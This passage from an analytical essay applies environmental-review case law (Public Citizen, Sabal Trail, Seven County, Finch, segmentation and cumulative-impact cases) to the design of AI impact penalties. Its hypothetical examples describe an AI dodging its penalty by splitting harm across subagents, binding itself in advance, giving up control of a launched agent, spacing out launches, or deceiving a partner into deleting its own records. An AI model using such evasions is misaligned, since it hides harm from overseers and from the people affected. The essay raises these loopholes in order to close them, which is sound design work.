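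### Mexican trucks and the power to prevent

An agency can also escape responsibility for an effect it had no power to stop. *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004) concerned Mexican trucks. In 1982, Congress had barred new Mexican carriers from operating in the United States, and the president planned to lift the ban. Congress then prohibited the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration from processing the carriers' applications until the agency issued new safety rules, so their trucks could not enter without those rules.

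Opponents argued that the safety agency had to examine the pollution from the trucks because their entry was foreseeable and would not have happened without the rules. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The agency had to register any carrier that was willing and able to meet the safety and financial requirements, so it could not refuse trucks because of their exhaust, and more information about the pollution could not have changed its decision. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the Court that an agency is not a "legally relevant cause" of an effect that its limited legal authority leaves it unable to prevent.

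The agency had assumed the ban would end and examined the pollution from its own roadside inspections. In terms of impact measures, it included the president's decision in the baseline and counted only the effects its own rules added.

The case also involved the Clean Air Act, whose rules on indirect emissions define control more strictly. They count emissions only if the agency can practicably control them and will keep doing so through a continuing programme, so the power to refuse at the start is not enough. Thomas quoted the Environmental Protection Agency's explanation that licensing an activity may be a necessary first step without making the licensing agency responsible, if it has no control over what follows.

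These two kinds of control lead to different results for created agents. The first AI could have refused to launch the cleaning agent, so under the approach in *Public Citizen* it is a relevant cause of the deletion. Under the Clean Air Act's approach, it would be responsible only if it could still direct the cleaning agent or its script after launch. A creator could then avoid responsibility by launching something it can't recall, which is the same incentive as in Armstrong's escape.

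### Sabal Trail and ordinary prudence

Thirteen years later, the pipeline case tested how far the trucks decision reached. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had approved three connected gas pipelines in the southeastern United States, including Sabal Trail. They would carry about 1.1 billion cubic feet of gas a day to power plants in Florida. FERC's impact statement did not estimate the carbon dioxide that the plants would release by burning the gas.

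The U.S. Court of Appeals held, by two votes to one, that FERC had to estimate the emissions or explain specifically why it couldn't. The court judged foreseeability by what a person of "ordinary prudence" would foresee. Such a person would easily have foreseen that the plants would burn the gas, since that was the purpose of the pipelines. FERC objected that the exact emissions depended on the demand for electricity and on how each plant operated. The majority replied that environmental review always involves some educated assumptions, which an agency can state so readers know how far to trust the result.

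FERC also could not leave out the emissions on the grounds that some of the gas would replace coal. An agency has to discuss both the good and bad effects of a project, even if it expects the good to outweigh the bad. A penalty that covers only the net change would hide the separate effects, so an AI that deleted one partner's records and recovered another's could report no impact.

The majority distinguished the trucks case on the ground that FERC could lawfully refuse a pipeline for environmental reasons, because Congress had told it to weigh "the public convenience and necessity". In earlier cases about gas export terminals, FERC had acted under a narrower delegation. It could have stopped the exports by denying a licence, but the law did not let it deny one because of the exports' effects.

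This version of the control test fits agencies better than AIs. Congress limits an agency's mandate for public reasons, but the first AI gets its mandate from the firm that benefits from the lower bill. If the firm told the AI to consider only storage costs, the AI would not have to consider the partner under this test. An impact measure exists to cover the harms that a narrow instruction leaves out, so its scope can't depend on that instruction.

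Judge Janice Rogers Brown dissented, arguing that a Florida state board broke the chain of causation because it separately decided whether to approve any new or expanded power plant. She also thought the utilities would find another way to get the gas if FERC refused. The majority answered that much of the gas was going to existing plants, that another agency's permit could not replace FERC's own review, and that the record showed no other workable way to deliver so much gas.

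In the storage example, an administrator who has to approve every new script would play the role of the Florida board. On Brown's view, the approval would make the deletion the administrator's concern and not the first AI's. That is reasonable if the administrator reads the script and might refuse it. But if the administrator approves everything the AIs submit, the first AI would escape responsibility even though the approval step made the deletion no less likely.

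### Seven County and separate projects

The Supreme Court took a more restrictive view in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on May 29, 2025. A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the remote Uinta Basin in the northeast of the state. The federal Surface Transportation Board approved it after writing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. Opponents argued that the Board should have looked harder at the extra drilling in the basin and the refining of the oil on the Gulf Coast, and the D.C. Circuit agreed.

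The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, with Justice Neil Gorsuch not participating. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the lower court should have deferred to the Board and that NEPA did not require the Board to consider the effects of upstream and downstream projects separate in time or place from the railway.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, accepted that a project's own effects may appear later or farther away, as when polluted run-off harms fish many miles down a river. But if a project might lead someone to build or use a separate project, the agency need not examine the separate project's effects, even if it could foresee those effects. One of his examples was a housing development that someone might later build near a highway. He held that the separate project breaks the chain of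 proximate causation. He also emphasised that the Board had no power to regulate drilling or refining.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority relied unnecessarily on policy. She thought the trucks case was enough to decide this one. She reasoned that the Board was not responsible for the effects of producing or burning the oil because it could not lawfully reject a railway over what people would do with the goods it carried. Her argument did not depend on whether the wells were a separate project.

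Commentators disagree about how much the case changed. *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, found that it "breaks little new ground". Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, wrote that it ended the modern era of environmental law as far as NEPA is concerned. Perkins Coie's description fits Sotomayor's opinion, which applies a rule from 2004, but it fits Kavanaugh's less well. Kavanaugh's opinion uses houses beside a highway, the standard example of an induced effect under the 1978 rules, as an example of something an agency may leave out. The Florida power plants would also seem to be separate projects under his approach, so the Sabal Trail decision is now a doubtful guide to US law, though it still states the foreseeability test clearly.

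Deference is harder to apply to AI. A court that defers lets the agency choose, within reason, where its analysis stops. An AI given the same choice would have a reason to stop on day 29.

### Finch and effects that are nearly certain

A year before *Seven County*, the UK Supreme Court reached almost the opposite result on similar facts in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). The council had permitted oil production at a site called Horse Hill. The developer's assessment covered the greenhouse gases released at the site, about 140,000 tonnes over the life of the project. It left out the burning of the oil, which would release roughly 10.6 million tonnes. Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, challenged the permission.

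In Britain too, an authority can approve a harmful project after an environmental assessment. Lord Leggatt explained in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (vLex) that the aim is for any consent to be given "with full knowledge of the environmental cost". The law requires an assessment of a project's likely significant effects, both direct and indirect. The New Law Journal reports that Leggatt, writing for a three-to-two majority, thought it "plain" that these included the emissions from burning the oil.

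Everyone in the case accepted that the oil would be refined and burned. Cornerstone Barristers' *Finch vs Surrey County Council* (2024) says the resulting emissions would "inevitably" arise. Leggatt thought this made the causal link about as strong as it could be, because extracting the oil was both necessary for the emissions and sufficient to cause them. Refining the oil did not break the link, since it doesn't change what people use oil for. He contrasted oil with steel, which might end up in many different products, so nobody assessing a steelworks could say much about the emissions from those products.

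Leggatt also rejected the argument that the emissions were outside the developer's control. The developer could prevent them by deciding to leave the oil in the ground, even without any authority over the refinery or the drivers who buy the fuel.

Near-certainty was enough for the emissions to count in *Finch*, but the majority did not require it. The law refers to "likely" effects, and everyone agreed that this one was inevitable, so Leggatt did not need to decide how likely an effect must be. A test that counts only near-certain effects is therefore stricter than the one the court applied.

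Lord Sales dissented, and Lord Richards agreed with him. Lord Sales thought emissions from burning the oil elsewhere were too remote to be effects of this project. He also thought a local planning authority was the wrong body to assess them, because national governments make policy on fossil fuels and can weigh energy supply against climate targets. An argument similar to his second one applies to AI. A single agent deciding whether to launch a helper may be badly placed to judge the combined effect of thousands of launches, and a limit set by the people running the whole system could work better than a term in each agent's penalty.

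Other courts have mostly followed the majority. In September 2024, a High Court judge in London quashed permission for a coal mine at Whitehaven, in northwest England. The developer had argued that its coal would merely replace coal from elsewhere. In January 2025, the Court of Session in Edinburgh ruled that the government had unlawfully approved the Rosebank oil field and the Jackdaw gas field without assessing the emissions from burning the oil and gas. That May, the EFTA Court, which interprets European Economic Area law for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, read the European directive behind the British rules the same way. In October 2025, the European Court of Human Rights found that Norway had not violated the rights of campaigners who sued it over Arctic oil licences, but it still expected states to assess combustion emissions before approving production.

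### The four tests as penalties

The tests of foreseeability, closeness, power to prevent and near-certainty can all enter an impact penalty as a weight on each possible harm:

R = Σ w(h) × [P(h if the AI launches) − P(h if it does nothing)] × L(h).

Here h is a possible harm, P is its probability as estimated on day 0, L is its size, and w is a number between 0 and 1. Setting w to 1 for every harm counts them all in full. Each legal test corresponds to a different rule for lowering w.

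Suppose the launch raises the chance that the partner loses its records from zero to 10 percent. Counting everything gives an R of 10. The lower bill is still worth 40 to the first AI, so the penalty prevents the launch if μ is above 4. The cut-offs and discounts in the table are invented.

| Test | Rule for w | Units counted | The penalty deters the launch if μ is above | How a creator could lower the count |
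|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | 1 if the harm has at least a 5% chance, otherwise 0 | 10 | 4 | Look only a short way ahead, or describe the harm in many small parts |
| Closeness | Halved for each created agent or tool between the AI and the harm | 2.5 | 16 | Add links |
| Power to prevent, judged at launch | 1 if the AI could have refused to launch | 10 | 4 | Arrange in advance to be unable to refuse |
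| Power to prevent, judged afterwards | 1 if the AI can still stop what it launched | 10 if it can, 0 if it can't | 4 if it can, no value if it can't | Give up control |
| Near-certainty | 1 if the harm has at least a 95% chance, otherwise 0 | 0 | No value is enough | Keep the outcome uncertain |

**Foreseeability.** A probability cut-off stops the AI from adding up endless remote possibilities, such as the capricious voter's breakfast. But somebody has to make the forecast, and an AI that stops looking too early counts none of the later effects, as with the seven-day rollout. The Sabal Trail case suggests a remedy, since the agency there had to give an estimate or explain why it couldn't. A separate system could make the forecast, and a missing or very short forecast could carry a high default penalty, so that the AI would gain nothing by not looking.

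Dividing up the harm is harder to prevent. If 20 partners each have a 1 percent chance of losing records worth 100 units, the expected loss is 20 units, but each individual loss falls below the 5 percent cut-off. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one partner loses its records is 18 percent, well above the cut-off. The designer therefore has to apply the cut-off to broad kinds of harm, as negligence law does, rather than to particular events.

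A discount for each link has the same weakness as Shapley shares, since a creator can reduce its penalty by lengthening the chain. In *Metropolitan Edison*, Rehnquist objected to the kind of link as well as the length of the chain, which suggests a better version. A designer could set w to 0 only for effects that pass through people's perception of a risk. Adding scripts to the chain would then not reduce the penalty. But an AI could still frighten the partner into deleting its own records, perhaps with a false warning about a virus, and the measure would not count that effect. An exception for deception would help, if the designer could define it.

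Requiring that the AI had the power to prevent an effect does little harm and some good when the designer judges control at the moment of launch. It excludes effects the AI could not have avoided, so the AI isn't penalised for events it merely took part in. However, the AI could get around this condition by binding itself. On day −1, it could install a rule that forces it to launch a cleaning agent whenever the bill passes some level, and on day 0 it could no longer refuse. The designer therefore has to apply the test to the installation of the rule as well, when the AI still had a choice.

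The 2020 regulations also excluded effects that would have happened anyway. An AI could misuse this exclusion if other AIs were ready to do the same job. Suppose two AIs are each set to launch a cleaning agent if the other doesn't. Each can correctly predict that, whatever it does, the partner will lose its records, so each has an R of zero. Judge Brown's argument that the utilities would find their gas elsewhere has the same structure. Chockler and Halpern's measure avoids the problem because it includes the case in which both AIs choose differently.

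**Near-certainty** is the weakest of the tests when used as the minimum probability for counting an effect. An AI could make its script delete the records with 90 percent probability instead of 100. The expected loss would fall only from 100 to 90, but the amount counted would fall from 100 to 0.

Near-certainty works much better as it was used in *Finch*, as a sufficient reason to count an effect. A designer could apply the closeness discount to uncertain harms and remove it for any harm with a probability above 95 percent. Adding a refinery, or a script, would then not change how much an expected outcome counts. In Leggatt's contrast between oil and steel, a cleaning agent that can only delete files is like oil, because its creator knows how it will be used. A general-purpose successor is more like steel, and its creator can say little in advance about any particular harm it will do. That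 is a poor reason to ignore the successor, since an agent with many possible uses may also be the most dangerous to release.

### One project or two?

Kavanaugh's opinion raises a question that the designer can't settle with any of these weights, which is whether the cleaning agent's conduct is a later effect of the first AI's project, like run-off in a river, or a separate project, like the houses beside the highway. The partner's loss counts in full if the conduct is a later effect and not at all if it is a separate project.

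Some facts support treating the deletion as separate. The cleaning agent chose its own method, the deletion happened a month after the launch, and the loss fell on another company. But lateness and distance aren't enough, because they would make the run-off separate too. The houses are separate because a developer decides afresh whether to build them, pays for them, needs permission from some other authority and can be sued. The wells and refineries in *Seven County* also had their own owners and regulators, so someone was still responsible for them even though the railway's review left them out.

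The cleaning agent has none of this. It exists only because the first AI launched it, it pursues the first AI's task, and nobody reviewed its plan. If the first AI's R leaves out the deletion, the deletion may not appear in any agent's objective. So it makes more sense to treat the launch and the deletion as one project. The nightly script is an even clearer case because it makes no decisions.

A successor model is a harder case. Suppose an AI helps to train a new model, and the laboratory then tests the model and decides to release it. The laboratory is a legal person making a new decision, and it can refuse. That looks like a separate project, or at least like the Florida board. But if the laboratory relies on the older AI's report that the successor is safe, its decision isn't independent of that AI, and the argument for ending the chain at the laboratory's decision is much weaker.

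A workable rule might treat a created agent's conduct as separate from its creator's only if someone outside the creator's control, with adequate information and real power to refuse, decided that the agent should act. This would prevent a creator from avoiding responsibility by launching a second AI to approve whatever the first one proposes. It would not stop a creator from spreading one plan over several launches, each too small to attract attention. US agencies have seen developers use that tactic, and environmental law has separate tests for it.

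Sotomayor's approach depends on whether the decision-maker could properly have taken the effect into account, regardless of whether a separate project caused it. The Surface Transportation Board could not, because of limits in its statute. An AI's limits come from its designer, who can permit it to weigh what its created agents will do. Under her reasoning, every harm that the first AI could foresee and could have prevented by not launching the agents would then count, including harm done by a clearly separate project. Although the two opinions led to the same result for the railway, applying them to an AI would produce very different penalties.

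## How does environmental review deal with effects split into small parts?

Environmental laws usually require a full review only when a project is likely to do more than a certain amount of damage. A developer can avoid a full review by dividing one large project into several small ones, a tactic lawyers call segmentation. Serious damage can also build up without a plan, when many people each do a little. Review law has separate rules for these two situations, both of which can arise when AIs launch agents.

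### A road and the timber it served

In 1980 the U.S. Forest Service planned a gravel road into the Jersey Jack area of an Idaho forest so it could sell timber there. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Service assessed the road alone and found no significant impact. It then wrote separate assessments for three timber sales and reached the same finding each time. It never wrote a full impact statement or examined the road and the logging together.

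The trial judge thought covering the sales "would require needless speculation", but the appeals court disagreed. Under the 1978 CEQ rules, agencies had to review "connected actions" in one statement. Two actions were connected if one triggered the other, one couldn't proceed without the other, or both were parts of a larger action that justified them. AASHTO's *Thomas v. Peterson*, a case summary from the association of state highway officials, quotes the court's finding that the sales could not go ahead without the road and that the Service would not have built the road "but for the contemplated timber sales".

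The court also rejected the argument that the sales were too uncertain to assess. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Thomas v. Peterson*, the court reasoned that sales definite enough to justify a road were definite enough to analyse. The same reasoning applies to an AI. If the first AI launches a cleaning agent because it expects to save 40 units, it has already predicted roughly what the agent will do, so it can hardly claim that the deletions are too unpredictable to include in R.

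This reasoning doesn't extend to every later plan. In 1994 the same court let the Forest Service leave out timber sales that it was contemplating but had not yet proposed, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Montana Ecosystems Defense Council v. Espy*.

### Logical termini and independent utility

The logging road had little purpose without the sales. Deciding which parts belong together is harder when each is useful on its own. Between 2010 and 2013, Tennessee Gas rebuilt the eastern leg of a pipeline that carries gas from Pennsylvania to New Jersey. It submitted the work to FERC, the federal energy regulator, as four projects. FERC reviewed the third, which included 40 miles of new pipe, without considering the others and found no significant impact. Opponents said this project cleared 265 acres of forest and the four together permanently deforested 628.

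In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the commission had unlawfully split up its review. The court relied on the rule about connected actions and on two tests from earlier transport cases. A part of a project has "logical termini" if it begins and ends at rational points, such as two cities that a highway joins. It has "substantial independent utility" if it would be worth building without the other parts.

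FERC argued that no end point on this pipeline was more logical than any other. The judges replied that, by that reasoning, FERC could have approved the pipeline in one-foot sections. FERC also pointed out that customers had signed contracts for the capacity that each project added. But FERC required such contracts before it would approve any new pipeline, so they didn't show that the third project made sense alone. The first project had added about 130 miles of pipe and capacity for 350,000 dekatherms of gas a day. The third added capacity for 636,000 with only 40 miles of pipe, because the expensive work was already finished in the first. All the gas also flowed through all four sections, with no exits between them.

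The tests work less well for networks. The judges treated an earlier case about widening a highway near Washington as different, because every road there helps traffic on many others. If mutual benefit were enough to make two projects count as one, no road could count as independent.

Timing also mattered, because all four pipeline projects were under construction or awaiting approval while FERC reviewed the third. The judges said a ten-year gap between the first and third projects would have supported treating them as independent. In a later case, the same court called the overlap in timing "critical", according to JD Supra's *Timing Is Almost Everything*. A developer could therefore try to avoid combined review by finishing one part before proposing the next.

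### Later phases

California's test for phases that a developer expects but hasn't formally approved comes from the state Supreme Court's decision in *Laurel Heights Improvement Assn. v. Regents of University of California* (1988). The university had bought a 354,000-square-foot building in a residential part of San Francisco and planned to move pharmacy research there, including work with toxic and radioactive materials. Its environmental report covered only the 100,000 square feet then available. The state transport department was leasing most of the rest, and the university argued that it had not yet formally decided how to use that space.

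The court held that a report must cover a future phase if the phase is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the initial project and is likely to change the project's scope, nature or environmental effects. The university failed this test because it had already estimated that the building would hold 460 people at first and 860 once the tenants left.

The judges were trying to balance the risk of reviewing so early that the review is mostly guesswork against the risk of reviewing after officials have spent money and want to continue. A phase that fails the test still needs its own review before anyone approves it, so leaving it out of the earlier review only postpones the analysis.

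Under this test, an AI that launches a cleaning agent would have to count the nightly script if it could foresee that the agent would probably automate its work. The AI would not have to predict which files the script would delete in its second year.

### Ireland's 70 hectares

An EU directive required countries to assess projects likely to have significant environmental effects, and let them set thresholds for some types of project. Ireland required an assessment for new forests only above 70 hectares. The area counted included any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years, which guarded against simple splitting.

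In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, found Ireland's size thresholds for environmental assessment inadequate. Different developers could plant trees next to one another without assessment if each stayed within 70 hectares over three years. Pettigo Plateau, a blanket bog in the case, covers about 2,097 hectares, so thirty developers could in principle have planted all of it. The rule for peat was worse. Ireland did not dispute that no peat extraction project had ever been assessed, although machines had greatly increased how much small producers could dig.

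Ireland objected that nobody had proved that developers were abusing the thresholds. The court held that the Commission didn't need such proof, because the defect was in the wording of the rules. Ireland later lowered its thresholds for forestry and peat, according to a summary published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. The court's standard seems right for an impact penalty too. If a designer can show on paper that splitting a task removes the penalty, the designer needn't wait for an AI to discover this before fixing the penalty.

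The court also criticised thresholds based only on size, since a small project can do great damage in a sensitive place. A limit on the number of files an agent may delete would have the same fault, because the partner's records might be a tiny fraction of the total.

### What remains of the US tests after 2025

CEQ's definition of connected actions ended with the rest of its rules in 2025, but some agencies have kept the idea. *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department's handbook largely follows the 1978 wording but specifies that the analysis covers the federal action and not independent nonfederal activities. This protection may not last, because the department moved most of its procedures out of regulations partly so that it could change them faster, as its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*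 (2026) explains.

Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, noted that the federal highway rules still required logical termini and independent utility. They warned that *Seven County*, which lets agencies leave out "separate projects", may make it harder to tell a separate project from an artificially separated one. The ruling still allows projects to be treated as one if they are closely connected in time and place, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Limits Scope of Environmental Review Under NEPA*. But courts must defer to the agency on whether they are. The D.C. Circuit later let FERC end its review of a pipeline at the border facility, according to ACOEL (2025), an association of environmental lawyers.

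Opponents who challenge environmental reviews in court now rarely win. The professional association NAEP counted four cases in 2025 that raised segmentation or connected actions, and the agencies won all four. It also reports that agencies had a 92 percent success rate across all types of claim in 13 cases decided after *Seven County*. Four cases are too few to show that segmentation claims can no longer succeed, but *Delaware Riverkeeper* might well be decided differently today.

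### Many people each doing a little

None of these tests helps if the projects really are separate. For those cases, the 1978 rules defined a cumulative impact as an action's incremental impact added to the impacts of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever takes them. Under the rules, such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

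The D.C. Circuit expected an agency to do this by identifying five things: the area the project would affect, the project's expected effects there, the other actions affecting the same area, the effects of those actions, and the overall result if all these effects accumulated. In the storage example, the "area" might be the partner's records. The first AI would have to find out who else was deleting them and estimate what would be left.

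In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), a case about coal mining on the northern Great Plains, the Supreme Court held that an agency must consider proposals together if they are pending before it at the same time and will have a "cumulative or synergistic" impact on a region. The Court did not require a study of the whole region's coal development, because nobody had proposed a regional plan.

Assessing cumulative impacts well is difficult. Nelson (2025), in *Information*, a chapter of a book on cumulative environmental problems, writes that most national assessment laws expressly require officials to consider these impacts. But she also finds that comparable data are often scarce, that people contributing to a problem may not want to share what they know, and that many damaging activities need no permit. Officials may also ignore the information they receive.

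Opponents in the pipeline case complained that FERC's assessment listed ten existing or proposed pipelines within fifty miles, with at least 240 miles of new or improved pipe in total, but didn't describe their combined effects in detail. The judges agreed that the assessment contained no meaningful cumulative analysis. Such cases can't show how often agencies fail, because opponents choose the worst reviews to challenge.

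US agencies are now doing less cumulative analysis. In June 2026, FERC's chair, Laura Swett, announced that the commission would stop doing cumulative analyses because the law didn't require them (Anchondo and Farah, 2026, *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*). The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) says that the Interior Department dropped its requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts. The department disputes that description. According to WilmerHale, it maintains that the scope of review hasn't changed and that cumulative analysis should focus on what the proposed action adds.

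A project's added effect may look trivial unless the reviewer also reports the total. Paterson (2026) argues in *After Cumulative Effects* that *Seven County* would have narrowed the review of the Keystone XL oil pipeline if the Court had decided it ten years earlier. The Court assumed that other agencies would review the separate projects, but Kranz and Perls point out that it did not consider how many of those projects might become exempt.

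### Twenty subagents and a threshold of 10

A designer might put a threshold in an impact penalty for the same reason that Ireland put one in its planning rules, to avoid spending effort on trivial effects. Suppose the penalty ignores any harm of 10 units or less and counts larger harms in full:

T(x) = x if x > 10, and 0 otherwise.

If the first AI launches one cleaning agent that costs the partner 100 units, T(100) = 100. If it launches twenty agents that each delete a twentieth of the records, and each deletion costs the partner 5, the designer who checks every launch separately gets

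20 × T(5) = 0.

The partner has still lost 100. With μ = 1 and a saving worth 40, the AI scores −60 if it uses one agent and 40 if it uses twenty. Ten agents would be enough to score 40, since a harm of exactly 10 doesn't count.

Adding up the harms before applying the threshold removes the advantage:

T(20 × 5) = T(100) = 100.

Dropping the threshold would also work here, because twenty harms of 5 add up to 100. It would not help with the kind of combined effects that *Kleppe* called synergistic. In the example of the three backup scripts, it takes two deletions to lose the records, so adding one script to none does no harm and removing one from three prevents none. A designer who examines the scripts one at a time therefore finds zero harm from each, and only comparing all three with none shows the harm of 100.

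The result also depends on the baseline. A stepwise inaction baseline takes earlier launches as given, so if the AI launches its twenty agents one after another, each launch adds only 5 and stays under the threshold. The older baseline, inaction from the start, measures the difference from a world in which the AI never acted, so the harm adds up to 15 by the third launch. This is an advantage of the older baseline, although it still encourages offsetting.

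### Which launches belong together?

To add up the harms, the designer needs a rule for grouping launches. Independent utility is an obvious candidate, and it works for chains of launches. The cleaning agent's script would have no purpose without the agent's task, and the agent needs some way to delete files, so the script and the agent belong in one group, as the road and the timber sales did.

The test fails on the twenty subagents. Each one saves about 2 units of storage cost, so each would be worth launching even if the other nineteen did not exist. The test would therefore treat them as twenty independent projects, and the penalty would again be zero. Tennessee Gas used its contracts to make this kind of argument, and the judges rejected it because it would have allowed a developer to divide a pipeline into hundred-yard segments. The judges could point to a single physical pipe, but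 nothing similar connects twenty agents working on twenty folders.

The wording of the old CEQ rule is more useful, because it covers parts that "depend on the larger action for their justification". The only reason to launch any of the twenty agents, including the one for folder 7, is the firm's instruction to cut the bill. Grouping the agents by instruction would therefore restore the 100. But an AI that can describe its own purposes could give a different one for each agent, such as tidying folder 7 or speeding up searches in folder 8. A record of who launched what is harder to manipulate.

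That suggests starting with every agent a creator launched, including those launched in turn by its agents. The creator could then ask for some launches to be considered separately by showing that they served unrelated requests, and someone it doesn't control would decide. FERC had a similar burden in the pipeline case, and it lost because it had not shown that the parts were independent.

An AI's total has to include the effects of all its descendants. Suppose the first AI launches ten managers, and each manager launches two agents that each cause the partner a loss of 5. Each manager's total is 10, which is not above the threshold. Only the first AI's total, 100, is above it.

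The table compares four ways of adding up the harms before applying the threshold. The partners lose 100 in every row.

| Arrangement | Each launch separately | By immediate creator | By first AI in the chain | By harmed partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent costs one partner 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One AI launches twenty agents, which each cost the same partner 5 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
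| One AI launches ten managers, which each launch two such agents | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| One AI launches twenty agents, which each cost a different partner 5 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Twenty unrelated AIs each launch one agent that costs the same partner 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

### When grouping goes too far

Grouping by creator can also combine unrelated harms. Suppose an AI assistant does 500 jobs for 500 customers, and each job causes an estimated harm of 0.1. The group's total is 50, so the penalty counts all of it, although no customer suffered more than a trivial harm. The longer an AI runs, the more likely it is to pass the threshold, after which the threshold no longer excludes any harm.

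Estimation errors make this worse. If the designer counts only harms and never lets an estimate fall below zero, false alarms add to the total and no negative errors offset them, so much of the 50 could be noise.

The form of the threshold also matters. With T, an AI whose total is 9.9 would refuse a useful job that adds 0.2, because its penalty would jump from 0 to 10.1. A designer can avoid the jump by counting only the part of the total above 10. The job would then add 0.1 to the penalty. The twenty cleaning agents would incur a penalty of 90 instead of 100, but avoiding the jump seems worth that reduction.

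A time limit would stop old harms from accumulating for ever, as Ireland's three-year rule did. But it would also let an AI avoid penalties by spreading out its launches. With a 30-day window, the first AI could launch two agents and cause 10 units of harm in each window without ever incurring a penalty. Launching all twenty agents would take about ten months. This is still better than letting it launch them all at once, since the partner might notice the missing files after the first few.

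The designer could also leave out agents that the AI has only thought about launching, as the court did with the contemplated timber sales. But an AI has done more than think about launching agents if it has reserved computing time for nineteen more, or promised savings that only twenty could deliver.

### Why adding up by creator misses unrelated AIs

In the table's last row, twenty firms each use their own AI, and each AI launches one agent that causes the same partner a loss of 5. No AI has split anything, and each creator's total is 5, so every penalty is zero even though the partner loses 100. Ireland's rule failed for the same reason, because it added up one applicant's planting but not the neighbours'.

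Adding up the harm to each partner fixes this case but misses an AI that spreads its damage thinly across twenty partners, so a designer would have to use both totals. Neither total would catch twenty unrelated AIs that each cause a different partner a loss of 5, though it isn't obvious that a penalty with a threshold should apply to them.

The harder problem is getting information about the other AIs' plans. On day 0, each AI can see its own plan and perhaps the damage already done. If all twenty decide at the same time, each may predict a loss of 5. FERC already had the related pipeline applications and only had to read them together. No equivalent office receives the plans of twenty AIs at twenty firms, and the firms may not want to reveal them.

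It is also unclear which AIs should incur the penalty. If they act one after another, the first two bring the partner's loss to 10 units and the third takes it over the threshold. Penalising only the third and later AIs, each for its own 5 units, covers 90 of the 100 units lost and rewards whoever acts first. Penalising all twenty covers the full loss, but the first two may have had no way to know that others would follow.

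A limit on the resource itself may be more practical. Nelson describes cumulative thresholds of this kind, which set the worst condition people will accept for a river or a species and compare the actual condition with it. The partner's storage provider sees every deletion, whichever firm's agent makes it, and could pause further deletions once losses reached 10. The firms would not have to agree about blame, and the twenty AIs would not have to predict one another's actions. Such a limit works only for harms that pass through a point one party can monitor.

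### Redoing the assessment after a change

All these totals rely on predictions, and agents can change after launch. For such problems, environmental law sometimes requires a new review. In California, an agency that has already assessed a project must prepare another report if substantial changes to the project or its circumstances require major revisions to the first.

Minor changes to a project don't require a new environmental report. In *Citizens Coalition Los Angeles v. City of Los Angeles*, the city created a new planning zone for large shops and placed a partly built superstore in it. Opponents wanted a new report, partly because the zone might lead to other superstores. The court accepted the city's finding that the store itself was the zone's only reasonably foreseeable consequence, and did not require another report.

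For a created agent, a comparable rule would list the changes that require a new estimate of harm. One would be the cleaning agent's decision to replace a single search with a nightly script, because the task would then continue indefinitely. Others would be gaining access to a partner's files or launching agents of its own. An impact penalty that the creator calculates only at launch can't account for these later changes. The first AI may have stopped running by the time the script appears, so someone else has to notice the change and redo the calculation.

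In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) propose borrowing from environmental impact statements while avoiding some of their faults. Drawing on research from the 1970s, they argue that officials assessed effects piecemeal and that the statements came to be used to justify projects rather than to hold anyone to account. They admire the rule that agencies had to respond to every public comment, although one project in 2020 received about 59,000 comments.

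They think documentation for AI has inherited the piecemeal approach. A "model card", a short standard description of a model's performance, records one model at one time, so it provides little information about a chatbot such as Meta's BlenderBot 3, which combined several models and changed in response to users. They see the opposite fault in Canada's official assessments of automated systems, whose yes-or-no questions cover effects but reveal little about the design that produces them.

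Mehta and colleagues prefer to start from the "reward report", in which designers state what a system should optimise, how they expect it to behave and whom it will affect. Designers keep updating the report after release and log every change to the system. Mehta and colleagues would add regular measurements on standard tests, and complaints and comments from users. They describe this as a sketch of a design problem and did not test whether such reports prevent harm.

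The proposal concerns changes that designers make, so it would need to be extended to agents that AIs launch. The scope of each report would also matter. Twenty reports on twenty cleaning agents would each show a loss of 5, and a reader could miss the total as easily as the Forest Service did with its separate assessments. A single log for the storage task would show the loss reaching 15 at the third launch, before the other seventeen agents had launched.

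## Who is legally answerable when an AI's subagent does harm?

On day 31, the partner firm wants compensation for the 100 units it lost. It can sue the firm that used the first AI or the company that developed it, but not the AI itself, the cleaning agent or the script, because none of these is a legal person. To choose between the two companies, lawyers mostly start from the rules for people who act through other people.

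### Delegates and employees

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, called the principal, under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of an influential summary of US law, allows an agent to appoint a subagent only if the agent has the authority to. The agent is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

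Suppose people did all the work in the storage example. The firm tells a manager to cut its bill and allows the manager to bring in help. The manager appoints a cleaner, who deletes the partner's records. Under the subagency rule, the manager answers to the firm for the cleaner's mistake, much as each agent does in the delegation chains that Tomašev and colleagues propose. But this rule determines only what the manager owes the firm, and the partner's claim depends on another rule because the partner is an outsider.

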